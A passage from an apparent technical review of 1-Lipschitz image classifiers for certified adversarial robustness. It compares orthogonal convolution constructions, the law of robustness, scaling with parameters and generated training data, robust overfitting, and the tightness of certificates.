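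The methods differ more in training time and memory than in accuracy. CPL trained only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution, and SOC took about three times as long. BCOP, Cayley and LOT were much slower. Doubling the number of channels quadruples the computation for an ordinary convolution but multiplies the computation for constructing a Cayley or LOT layer by eight. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory.

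CPL failed with numerical errors on CIFAR-100 at the second-smallest size, in both the 10-hour and 24-hour runs. One BCOP network reached 9.8% accuracy on Imagenette, no better than guessing among ten classes.

The results are evidence against several explanations of the accuracy gap. SOC and LOT are slow to train but among the best performers, which suggests that slow training is not the main problem. AOL, CPL and SLL may shrink the gradient, but Prach and colleagues found no evidence of vanishing gradients, and CPL ranks near the top. The separate sets of orthogonal convolutions also have no consistent effect. AOL, which does not have them, is within 0.2 points of BCOP's certified accuracy on three datasets and 3.8 points ahead on Tiny-ImageNet.

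Prach and colleagues think that initialization affects performance. SOC, CPL and SLL contain a direct path from input to output, and AOL and LOT start as the identity. BCOP and Cayley have neither property and generally did worse. They suggest this is because MinMax reduces the variation in the signal when it alternates with layers far from the identity. SLL fits this pattern poorly, since it ties with Cayley for the lowest certified accuracy on CIFAR-100. One could test the explanation directly by initializing Cayley layers at the identity too, which only requires setting their free parameters to zero. If their accuracy then rose to LOT's level, the difference would be due to optimization.

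### Seven constructions in a stronger network

The earlier layer comparison by Lai and colleagues, which used the LiResNet architecture and generated training images, includes four of the constructions that Prach and colleagues compared. The results for each layer, which Hu and colleagues reprint, are percentages, with CIFAR-10 first and CIFAR-100 second. "Measured bound" is LiResNet's own method, which does not force the layers to be orthogonal. Cholesky makes layers orthogonal using a matrix factorization.

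| Layer | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 87.2 / 61.6 | 78.3 / 49.1 | 54.5 / 27.2 |
| SOC | 86.6 / 60.9 | 78.2 / 48.9 | 54.1 / 27.8 |
| Measured bound | 86.7 / 61.1 | 78.1 / 48.9 | 54.2 / 27.6 |
| Cayley | 86.7 / 61.1 | 77.7 / 48.7 | 54.3 / 27.5 |
| SLL | 85.6 / 59.4 | 76.8 / 47.6 | 53.3 / 27.0 |
| Cholesky | 85.4 / 59.4 | 76.6 / 47.4 | 53.3 / 26.9 |
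| LOT | 85.7 / 59.4 | 76.4 / 47.6 | 52.2 / 26.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the seven constructions differ by less than two points in both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255. The best is still about seven points below the unconstrained ResNeXt in clean accuracy, so choosing among them cannot close the gap.

A construction's rank in one study is a poor guide to how well it would train elsewhere. SOC ranks first in both studies among the four constructions they share, but the other three appear in opposite orders. With equal training time, the order by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is LOT, SLL, Cayley, while in LiResNet it is Cayley, SLL, LOT. The memory limits on LOT may explain part of this difference.

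In this network, neither the limits on what a particular formula can represent nor the orthogonality requirement appears to reduce accuracy much. BRO has the highest clean accuracy even though its matrices are always their own inverses, which prevents a single layer from representing most rotations. The measured bound is no better than SOC or Cayley, although it requires no orthogonalization and has no separate sets of weights in which training could get stuck.

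The rest of the architecture may partly explain the small spread. LOT had two layers where BRO had twelve, yet lost only 1.5 points of clean accuracy, so the convolutions that varied may contribute little to the result. All seven networks also share their loss, their activation and the large orthogonal dense layers at the end, and all must reach large margins with a small Lipschitz constant. A difficulty that lowered every network's accuracy by five points would not change the spread.

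### Starting from a known good solution

If a network can represent a solution but training doesn't find one at least as good, the problem is optimization. To test for this, a researcher could build a 41-layer SOC network by adding identity layers to a trained 16-layer network, train it further, and compare its training loss with that of a 41-layer network trained from scratch. A lower loss for the constructed network would prove that ordinary training misses better solutions. Equal losses would prove less, because both runs could be stuck at poor solutions.

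LipNeXt allows a test that requires no new training. On CIFAR-10, the version with 256 million parameters has a clean accuracy of 85.0% when trained without generated images and 88.2% when trained with them. Both networks have the same architecture, so limited capacity does not explain the lower accuracy. One could compute the training loss of both networks on the original CIFAR-10 images alone. If the network trained with generated images had the lower loss, the other network's training must have failed to reach a lower loss that was possible with the same architecture. If it had the higher loss, the other network would have fitted the original images better but generalized worse, which would suggest a shortage of data.

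A third design works for any construction. A trained 1-Lipschitz network, the teacher, scores a large set of images, and a second network with the same architecture learns to reproduce those scores from a random initialization. The teacher's weights would give zero error, so any training error that remains after long training is due to optimization. Repeating this with teachers that have increasingly large margins would show whether larger margins are harder to learn, even when the network can represent them.

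## Are these networks too small?

Larger 1-Lipschitz networks correctly classify and certify more images, but the gains are small relative to the added size. Going from one to two billion parameters added about one point to LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet, where it trails ResNet-50 by about 19 points. A theorem called the law of robustness suggests that smooth functions need many more parameters than ordinary ones. How many more depends on properties of images that are hard to measure. For ImageNet, estimates of the number of parameters needed range from well below the size of current networks to about a hundred times that size.

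### The law of robustness

A model with n adjustable parameters can usually fit n data points exactly, much as n unknowns suffice to solve n equations. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting the points smoothly can take far more. If each of the n points has d coordinates and the model has p parameters, its Lipschitz constant L must satisfy, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

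L ≥ √(nd/p).

Keeping L near 1 therefore takes about nd parameters, d times as many as fitting the points without regard to smoothness. The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The parameters are bounded, and a small change to them changes the model's output only a little. Neural networks with bounded weights qualify.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that the values of any Lipschitz function cluster tightly around their average. High-dimensional Gaussian data behave this way, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
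- The labels contain noise, and the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise level. Its average squared error is then lower than that of somebody who knew the true relationship but not the noise.

The proof begins with a single function of Lipschitz constant L and random labels of 1 and −1. To fit the labels, the function must take values far apart on the two groups of inputs. Isoperimetry implies that, for at least one of the two labels, the function gives a random input the right value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), so the chance of fitting all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but roughly exp(p) of them are enough to approximate all the others. One of these can fit the labels by chance only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

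The bound is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke show this by placing a smooth bump on every data point, with the label as its height. Random points in many dimensions lie far apart, so the bumps do not overlap and the slope stays moderate. Storing the positions and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

For deep networks in general, the bound weakens as layers are added. This effect nearly disappears when the product of the layers' spectral norms stays small, as it does in every 1-Lipschitz network, so extra layers help only through the parameters they add. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one does not avoid the law either, except by a logarithmic factor.

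### Estimates for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images with 150,528 values each at 224 × 224 pixels, so nd is about 1.9 × 10¹¹. If a network literally needs nd parameters, the LipNeXt with 256 million is large enough for CIFAR-10, but BRONet-L has less than half the required number. The largest LipNeXt has about 1% of the parameters required for ImageNet.

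Two of the numbers in this calculation are doubtful, starting with d. Images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel arrays, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds if d is replaced by an effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which images vary. For ImageNet, they assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count, which gave an estimate of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so they suggested, in reasoning they called highly speculative, that good robust models might not exist yet because networks were too small. The usual ImageNet benchmark also has only one eleventh as many images as they assumed, and correcting for that lowers the estimate to a range that includes the size of the largest LipNeXt.

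The required number of parameters also depends on the scale of the data. The simple form of the law assumes that a typical input lies about 1 away from the average input. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a colour value is about 0.25, so a typical CIFAR image lies about 0.25 · √3,072, or 14, from the average. When the data is spread out 14 times as far, a function can fit the same labels with a slope 14 times smaller, and the required number of parameters falls by a factor of 14², or about 200.

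| Assumptions for ImageNet | Parameters needed for L = 1 |
|---|---|
| d is the number of colour values, data at unit scale | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Bubeck and Sellke's estimate, 14 million images | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ |
| The same with 1.28 million images | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ |
| Effective dimension of 40, a published estimate that they cite | 5 × 10⁷ |
| d is the number of colour values, pixels between 0 and 1 | 2 × 10⁷ |

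All of these estimates set the unknown constants to 1. In the last row, a slope of 1 and labels of 1 and −1 correspond to a certified radius of 1 in a two-class problem, and smaller radii would need even fewer parameters. The estimates vary too widely for us to determine from the law whether a network of two billion parameters is too small.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with one experiment, on handwritten digits. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters, which is closer to the experiment than the roughly 60,000 that one parameter per image would give. But the effective dimension was a guess, and the experiment limited how much each pixel could change rather than the Euclidean length of the whole change.

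The law is considerably weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of order √(n/p) for arbitrary data, under which a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough, possibly as few as 50,000 for CIFAR-10. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further extensions, including one to common classification losses (the original theorem uses squared error) and a bound of order n^(1/d) for data in a bounded region. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this last bound is hardly a restriction.

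The law also concerns the fit to noisy training labels, and a network can classify new images well without fitting the noise. The law does not apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level. It is consistent with the 1-Lipschitz network that learned random CIFAR-100 labels, because that network could fit them with tiny margins. Scaling its scores up to 1 and −1 would make its Lipschitz constant very large.

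In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) added a million generated images to CIFAR-10, and the certified accuracy of a LiResNet with 49 million parameters rose by about three points. The added images multiplied nd by 21, so if nd set the necessary size, the task should have become harder for a small network.

### The early plateau

Until 2023, making these networks deeper usually did not help. Hu, Zou and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with 6, 12 and 18 blocks. A block is the unit of one or two convolutions that the design repeats. All three kinds used the GloRo method, the same loss and 256 channels. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at 36/255, in %.

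| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Ordinary residual blocks | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 77.9 / 64.0 | 74.2 / 60.3 | 79.9 / 65.5 |
| 12 | 72.5 / 59.2 | 74.0 / 60.0 | 80.4 / 66.3 |
| 18 | did not converge | 73.9 / 60.1 | 81.0 / 66.6 |

LiResNet was the only design that improved with depth, and its gains were small. At 36 blocks it reached 81.2% and 66.9%, no better than at 30. On Tiny-ImageNet, certified accuracy peaked at 24 blocks. Widening the network helped a little more. Going from 64 to 512 channels, which multiplies the weights in each block by 64, added 2.3 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 2 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

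Hu, Leino and colleagues suspect that loose Lipschitz bounds caused the plateau. The network's bound is the product of its blocks' bounds, so small errors compound. If each block's bound were 1% too high, the bound for 36 blocks would be 43% too high, and training would restrict the network more than necessary. This can't be the whole explanation, because SOC networks also lost accuracy with depth, and for orthogonal layers the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is essentially exact.

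Additional parameters helped more in dense layers, in which every output depends on every input. Eight such layers with 2,048 values each hold about 34 million weights but need little computation, because each weight is used once per image, while a convolution applies its weights at every position. Adding them after the convolutions raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. Another eight added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. Layers that mix information across positions, a substitute for the attention used in transformers, changed the results by 0.3 points or less in either direction.

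Orthogonalizing the dense part of the network added another 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. This step barely changes the number of parameters, so the network had not been using its existing parameters fully.

Comparisons between designs also show that parameter count is a poor measure of capacity. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced SLL, attributes improved certified robustness to larger networks. But *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) reports that a Sandwich network with 39 million parameters beats an SLL network with 1.1 billion on Tiny-ImageNet, with 24.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 against 23.2%. On CIFAR-100, the largest SLL network (236 million) beats a Sandwich network with 26 million, but a LiResNet with 5 million comes within 0.2 points of the SLL network. The counts are also uncertain,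 since LiResNet's developers give 86 million parameters for their first ImageNet network and the LipNeXt paper gives 51 million.

### LipNeXt's scaling study

Hu and colleagues varied the width (number of channels) and depth (number of blocks) of LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with a certified radius of 1. They first kept the depth at 32 and varied only the width. Each row has about twice as many parameters as the one before, from 64 million to one billion. Accuracies are in %.

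| Width | Clean | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |

Each doubling added an average of 2.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points of certified accuracy, and the gains did not shrink over the range tested. This is the best evidence that earlier 1-Lipschitz networks were too small for ImageNet.

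Increasing depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 16 to 32 blocks raised clean accuracy by 2.3 points and certified accuracy by 1.5, and going from 32 to 64 raised them by another 1.2 and 0.7. At 128 blocks, clean accuracy rose another half a point to 47.5%, but certified accuracy fell slightly to 26.8%.

However, the network with 128 blocks and a width of 2,048 appears twice in the paper with different results. In a second comparison, where every network has one billion parameters, it reaches 50.1% clean and 28.9% certified accuracy. With these figures, doubling the depth from 64 to 128 blocks would have added 3.1 points of clean accuracy and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, about as much as a doubling by width. Hu and colleagues do not explain why the two results differ. The higher figures are consistent with the rest of the second comparison, where 32 blocks did best and clean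 accuracy stayed between 49.5% and 51.7% for every depth from 8 to 128. The apparent limit on depth may therefore come from one bad run or a misprint.

On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues report a single doubling, from one to two billion parameters. It added 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 of certified accuracy for the networks trained for radius 36/255, and 0.8 and 1.3 for those trained for radius 1. They describe the gains from scaling as non-saturating, but one doubling is too little to establish a trend, and these gains are well below the average per doubling on 400 classes. At 1.1 points per doubling, reaching ResNet-50's 76% would take about 17 doublings, or over 100,000 times as many parameters. At the 400-class average of 2.8 points, it would take seven doublings, for a network of some 250 billion parameters, though there is no good reason to expect either rate to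 hold that far.

### Does size help clean accuracy more than certified accuracy?

Enlarging a network usually raises clean accuracy by more percentage points than certified accuracy. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, and some of the new correct predictions will always have small margins. The table therefore gives the percentage of correct predictions that have a certificate, for a smaller and then a larger version of the same design.

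| Test set and radius | Parameters | Clean | Certified | Share of correct predictions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 5 → 49 million (LiResNet) | 78.7 → 81.3 | 64.4 → 66.9 | 82 → 82 |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 5 → 49 million (LiResNet) | 52.1 → 55.2 | 36.3 → 38.3 | 70 → 69 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 5 → 49 million (LiResNet) | 40.8 → 44.6 | 29.0 → 30.6 | 71 → 69 |
| ImageNet, 400 classes, 1 | 64 million → 1 billion (LipNeXt) | 40.5 → 51.7 | 22.9 → 30.0 | 57 → 58 |
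| ImageNet, 36/255 | 1 → 2 billion (LipNeXt) | 55.9 → 57.0 | 40.3 → 41.2 | 72 → 72 |
| ImageNet, 1 | 1 → 2 billion (LipNeXt) | 40.2 → 41.0 | 21.1 → 22.4 | 52 → 55 |

The share of correctly classified images that are also certified hardly changes in most rows, even when the network becomes 16 times larger. Larger networks certify more images mainly because they classify more of them correctly.

On CIFAR-10 with generated images, clean accuracy rose by 4.5 points when the parameter count increased from 256 to 512 million, but certified accuracy at 72/255 rose by only 0.6 points. Subtracting the published accuracies from one another gives the percentage of test images in each range of certified radius.

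| Test images | CIFAR-10, 256 million | CIFAR-10, 512 million | CIFAR-100, 256 million | CIFAR-100, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 11.8 | 7.3 | 37.9 | 36.4 |
| Radius below 36/255 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| 36/255 to 72/255 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| 72/255 to 108/255 | 13.1 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| 108/255 or more | 54.9 | 55.8 | 27.5 | 28.3 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the growth is in the two groups with small radii. On CIFAR-100, the main change is that many images the smaller network already classified correctly now have radii above 36/255. On both datasets, the share of images with radii above 72/255 grows by less than a percentage point.

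The training loss may be responsible for that. LipNeXt uses EMMA, which stops raising the required radius once an image reaches a target radius. The original LiResNet recipe set this target at 72/255, twice the test radius. If LipNeXt's CIFAR training used a similar target, the loss did little to increase radii further, even in a very large network. The ImageNet networks trained for radius 1 fit this explanation, because the doubling improved their certified accuracy more than their clean accuracy. Retraining both CIFAR networks with a higher target would show whether the loss is responsible.

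### How small can an unconstrained network be?

Unconstrained networks can match these clean accuracies with very few parameters. In 2015, He and others reported about 91% on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet with 0.27 million parameters and about 93% for one with 0.66 million. To reach 92.7%, LipNeXt needs generated images and 512 million parameters, nearly 800 times as many as the larger ResNet. On ImageNet, LipNeXt classifies about 57% of images correctly with two billion parameters, the same accuracy as SqueezeNet, a compact network from 2016 with 1.2 million.

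When trained only for clean accuracy, 1-Lipschitz networks are about five to nine times as large as unconstrained networks of similar accuracy, not hundreds of times, so the constraint alone does not explain the larger factors. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* reports orthogonal networks trained this way that reached 91.5% on CIFAR-10 with 2.3 million parameters and 68.2% on ImageNet with 53.1 million. ResNet-18 reaches about 70% on ImageNet with 12 million. The rest of the difference arises when the network must also produce large margins, which the law of robustness and Leino's argument about corners both predict will require more capacity.

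An experiment by Hu, Zou and colleagues isolates the effect of the margins better because it keeps the architecture the same. They trained LiResNet on subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes, once in the ordinary way and once for certificates at radius 1. Going from 100 to 1,000 classes lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points with ordinary training and about 30 with certified training. They suggest that keeping a gap of twice the radius between all pairs of classes becomes harder as the number of classes grows.

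If a lack of parameters caused the steeper drop, the drop should shrink in much larger networks. LipNeXt allows a rough check. With one billion parameters and a radius of 1, its clean accuracy falls 11.5 points, from 51.7% on 400 classes to 40.2% on all 1,000. The ordinary LiResNet, with less than a tenth of the parameters, lost less than that over the wider range from 100 to 1,000 classes.

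## Is there too little training data?

On CIFAR-10, adding about a million generated images to LipNeXt's training set raises certified accuracy more than quadrupling the network's size does. At a radius of 36/255, going from 64 to 256 million parameters adds 2.0 points, and the generated images add another 6.0. Poor generalization, where the large margins a network learns on training images do not carry over to new ones, would explain this. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) reports a clear example, a 1-Lipschitz network with 93% certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 62% on the test images. There is much less evidence for ImageNet.

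### Robust overfitting

A network overfits when further training improves its results on the training images and worsens them on new ones. Ordinary deep networks overfit little, and their test results often keep improving after they have fitted every training image. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarially trained networks do overfit. After a certain point in training, the networks' loss on attacked training images keeps falling while their loss on attacked test images rises, a pattern the paper named robust overfitting.

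Under Euclidean attacks of radius 128/255, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 28.4% at its lowest point in training to 31.1% at the end. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 56.8% to 62.5%. Stopping training when the error is lowest avoids this increase, and the simplest form of adversarial training then did as well as newer methods. More data was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, together with early stopping, reduced the error from 46.7% to 40.2% under attacks that limit the change to each pixel value.

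Hu and colleagues use the same term for what happens when LipNeXt is made larger but trained without generated images. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raises clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowers certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. The same network reaches 88.2% clean accuracy and 54.9% certified accuracy at that radius when its training set includes generated images, so a lack of capacity can't be the reason.

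This differs somewhat from what Rice and colleagues found, which was that accuracy under attack falls with longer training but larger networks still do better. A shortage of data should also hurt more on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, yet the larger LipNeXt does better there at every radius. The drop on CIFAR-10 may come partly from trading large margins for clean accuracy. Tracking certified accuracy on training and test images throughout training would show how much of the drop is due to overfitting.

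### How much generated images add

Hu, Leino and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated images while keeping the enlarged LiResNet the same. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at 36/255.

| Images in each training batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |
| One generated per real image | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| Two generated per real image | 77.1 | 49.2 |
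| Three generated per real image | 78.1 | 50.1 |

The best mixture of real and synthetic images adds 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100. Even a network trained only on synthetic images outperforms one trained only on real images.

These experiments used about a million generated images for CIFAR-10. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) tested whether more would help. They trained the original LiResNet and networks with LOT layers on CIFAR-10, drawing 70% of the images in each pass from a generated set. The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy at 36/255, both in %, for the largest version of each network after its longest training.

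| Generated images available | LOT | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 / 64.4 | 79.3 / 65.2 |
| 1 million | 81.2 / 68.9 | 80.2 / 68.1 |
| 5 million | 81.4 / 69.1 | 80.3 / 68.1 |
| 10 million | 81.2 / 69.0 | 80.0 / 68.1 |

The gains level off at about a million images, and too little training time to use the larger sets doesn't explain this. Each pass includes 35,000 generated images, so training used 21 million over the LOT network's 600 passes and 84 million over LiResNet's 2,400. That is enough to use each of the 10 million images about twice for LOT and eight times for LiResNet.

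Longer training did help when the training data included generated images, though. With 5 million generated images, going from 200 to 600 passes raised the LOT network's certified accuracy from 67.5% to 69.1%, compared with a change of only 0.1 points without generated images.

### Do the images cure overfitting or underfitting?

Hu, Leino and colleagues think that underfitting is a bigger problem for Lipschitz networks than overfitting, because the networks use much of their limited capacity on hard images, such as outliers and images close to the decision boundary. Training accuracy rises faster when generated images are added, which suggests that these images are easier to classify on average. Adding them therefore leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary.

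If generated images mainly relieve underfitting, they should most help networks that do about equally badly on training and test images. If they mainly improve generalization, they should most help networks with a wide gap between training and test accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues report that this gap is a good predictor of the gain in certified accuracy, which favours the generalization explanation. They compared four designs, two of them built for a different distance measure.

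Prach and Lampert tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks can fit CIFAR-10 with large margins. They set the offset in the loss to √2, the margin needed for a radius of 1, switched off random cropping and flipping of the training images, and trained for 3,000 epochs. A network of eight dense AOL layers then certified nearly all the training images at radius 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. Its certified accuracy was far lower on test images than on training images at every radius.

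This shows that neither capacity nor optimization prevents a 1-Lipschitz network from fitting 50,000 photographs robustly if it trains for long enough. The random-label experiment of Béthune and colleagues left that question open because their network fitted its labels with tiny margins. Prach and Lampert point out that fitting the whole distribution of such images could still require a larger network.

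One 1-Lipschitz architecture was also trained for two different goals by changing a single number in the loss. With one setting, it reached 93.2% clean accuracy but had no certified predictions at a radius of 36/255. With the other, it reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. The architecture can therefore generalize well or fit robustly, but nobody has yet made one network do both at the level of an ordinary classifier.

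### Why robust learning could need more images

Prach and Lampert's explanation is that ordinary networks rely on faint features that a robust network has to ignore. They prove that this can raise the amount of data needed without limit. For a training set of 50,000 examples, their construction works as follows:

1. Each example has 22 strong features, each 1 or −1 at random.
2. A table with one entry for each of the 4.2 million possible combinations determines the class. The entries are arbitrary, so knowing some of them gives no information about the others.
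3. A 23rd feature has the same sign as the class but a tiny size δ.

An ordinary classifier can use the faint feature to identify the class and is always right. An attacker can erase that feature with a change of length δ, so a robust classifier has to use the table instead. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the table's entries, and the classifier can only guess the rest. Averaged over all possible tables, its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. Yet a perfect robust classifier exists, because a classifier with the full table built in would classify every example correctly despite any change shorter than 1.

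In Tsipras and colleagues' example, robustness must lower accuracy, so no classifier is both robust and perfectly accurate. Prach and Lampert consider their own example, in which such a classifier exists, a better model for photographs, because people recognize the objects in photographs accurately even after small changes to the image.

Real classes do not follow an arbitrary table, so the theorem shows only what can happen. To test whether CIFAR-10 has useful faint features, Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained networks on images rebuilt from some of these components (all figures in %, certified at 36/255).

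| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz, certified on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

The last 2,560 components hold only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them classifies 85% of the test images correctly, while the 1-Lipschitz network does no better than chance. The first 16 components vary strongly, and networks can fit the training images with them but generalize poorly to new images. This resembles the construction, in which the strong features are hard to learn from and a faint one is easy.

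Small variance does not fully explain the failure on the last 2,560 components. A typical CIFAR image lies about 14 from the average image. In these components, which hold 2% of the variance, it lies about 2 from the average, and two images typically lie about 2.8 apart. Certifying both at a radius of 36/255 requires a separation of only 0.28, so a 1-Lipschitz function could separate most of the training images by memorizing them. The signal that distinguishes the classes is probably much weaker than the total variation, so a rule that generalizes would not have a large margin. Small variance alone is a serious obstacle for the last 1,024 components, where the typical distance is only about 0.28. An ordinary network still classifies 39% of the test images correctly from those 1,024 components.

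### Five points per doubling

Prach and Lampert also trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 to measure how certified accuracy depends on the number of training images. They kept computation equal, so a network with half the images made twice as many passes through them. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five points. More computation on the same images helped much less, and its effect levelled off.

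In one study, dense networks did about as well as convolutional ones after long training. Convolutions normally help a network learn from few images, because a pattern learned at one position applies at every other. That advantage seems to be small in robust classification, which may partly explain why robust classification needs more images.

Prach and Lampert suggest why the gain per doubling is constant. Suppose a prediction depends only on the few training images most similar to the image being classified. The chance that the n-th training image is among them is proportional to 1/n. Adding up these chances from n to 2n gives about the same total for every n, so each doubling adds about the same number of useful images. The gain must eventually shrink, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On the easier MNIST digits, the curve had already flattened at high accuracy, while on CIFAR-100 it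 was almost flat for the smallest subsets, from which the network learned little.

In their tutorial, Brau and colleagues correctly repeat the paper's figure of five points per doubling of the training data. If the trend held, a gain of 20 points would take four doublings, from 50,000 real images to 800,000, and would raise the accuracy of Prach and Lampert's network from about 62% to 82%.

Adding generated images has not produced gains of this size. A million generated images make the training set 21 times as large, or 4.4 doublings, which should add 22 points. The actual gains were 8.9 points for the enlarged LiResNet, 6.0 for LipNeXt and 4.5 for the LOT network. Going from one to ten million should add another 16 points, but it added almost nothing in Altstidl and colleagues' experiments. These results do not fit Brau and colleagues' statement that certified accuracy rises monotonically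 with the number of generated images.

Prach and Lampert also saw the gains fade when they trained networks of fixed size on up to a million generated images. They suspect that the networks were too small and that generated images have lower quality. Their estimates for randomized smoothing, which uses an ordinary network, kept improving on the same images, so the images still contained something to learn. This suggests that the size or training of the 1-Lipschitz networks limited the gains.

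In 2024, Bartoldson and others fitted a similar scaling law for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It does not carry over directly to 1-Lipschitz networks, because it covers attacks that limit the change to each pixel value and predicts accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy. According to Brau and colleagues, their best network used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74%. The law predicts a plateau near 90%, which would take about 10³⁰ operations to reach, up to a billion times as many. Bartoldson and others also showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the images no longer look like their original class. Even unlimited data would therefore not bring robust accuracy to 100% under this kind of attack.

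### Do generated images bring in outside information?

In their CIFAR experiments, both Hu, Leino and colleagues and Altstidl and colleagues used generators trained only on the dataset's own training images, so comparing their networks with ones trained on CIFAR alone is largely fair. A generator trained on other photographs would have passed on information that CIFAR lacks. Outside information did enter through the ResNeXt that filtered Hu, Leino and colleagues' images, but the filtering raised certified accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100. Altstidl and colleagues chose their million images at random and still found clear gains.

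The gains from generated images complicate the data explanation, because a generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs cannot supply new information. It can only interpolate between them using its built-in assumptions about images. The gains therefore show that a 1-Lipschitz network trained on the photographs alone does not extract all the usable information in them. The experiments with subsets suggest that more real photographs would probably help too, but better augmentation or an architecture with more suitable assumptions might also help.

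### Does the explanation fit ImageNet?

On ImageNet, adding two million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 3.1 points. The added images made the training set about 2.6 times as large, so the gain was 2.3 points per doubling, close to the 2.0 points that the enlarged LiResNet gained on CIFAR-10. At this rate, it would take about nine doublings to raise BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet by 20 points.

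On ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy still rises between one and two billion parameters, with no drop like the one on CIFAR-10 at 256 million. This suggests that capacity is a tighter limit on ImageNet, but there could still be too little data, since Rice and colleagues' networks also improved with size while overfitting.

Certified accuracy on the training images would be much better evidence. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of the test images at 36/255. If it certified 90% of the training images, poor generalization would be the main problem, as in Prach and Lampert's CIFAR-10 experiments. If it certified only 45%, it would be failing even on the images it was trained on, and closing the gap between training and test accuracy would add at most about four points. The ImageNet comparison in the LipNeXt paper gives only test accuracies, so it doesn't show which case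 is closer to the truth.

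## How tight and how sound are the certificates?

A correct prediction can lack a certificate because a small change to the image overturns it, or because the proof is too loose to rule this out. On the networks that researchers have both certified and attacked, attacks overturn at least 40% of the correct predictions that lack certificates, so tighter proofs could certify at most 60% of them. Coding errors and numerical rounding have also led programs to certify predictions that attacks then overturned. At radii of practical interest, the known cases involve deliberately altered networks or inputs constructed to trigger the error.

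### Certificates compared with attacks

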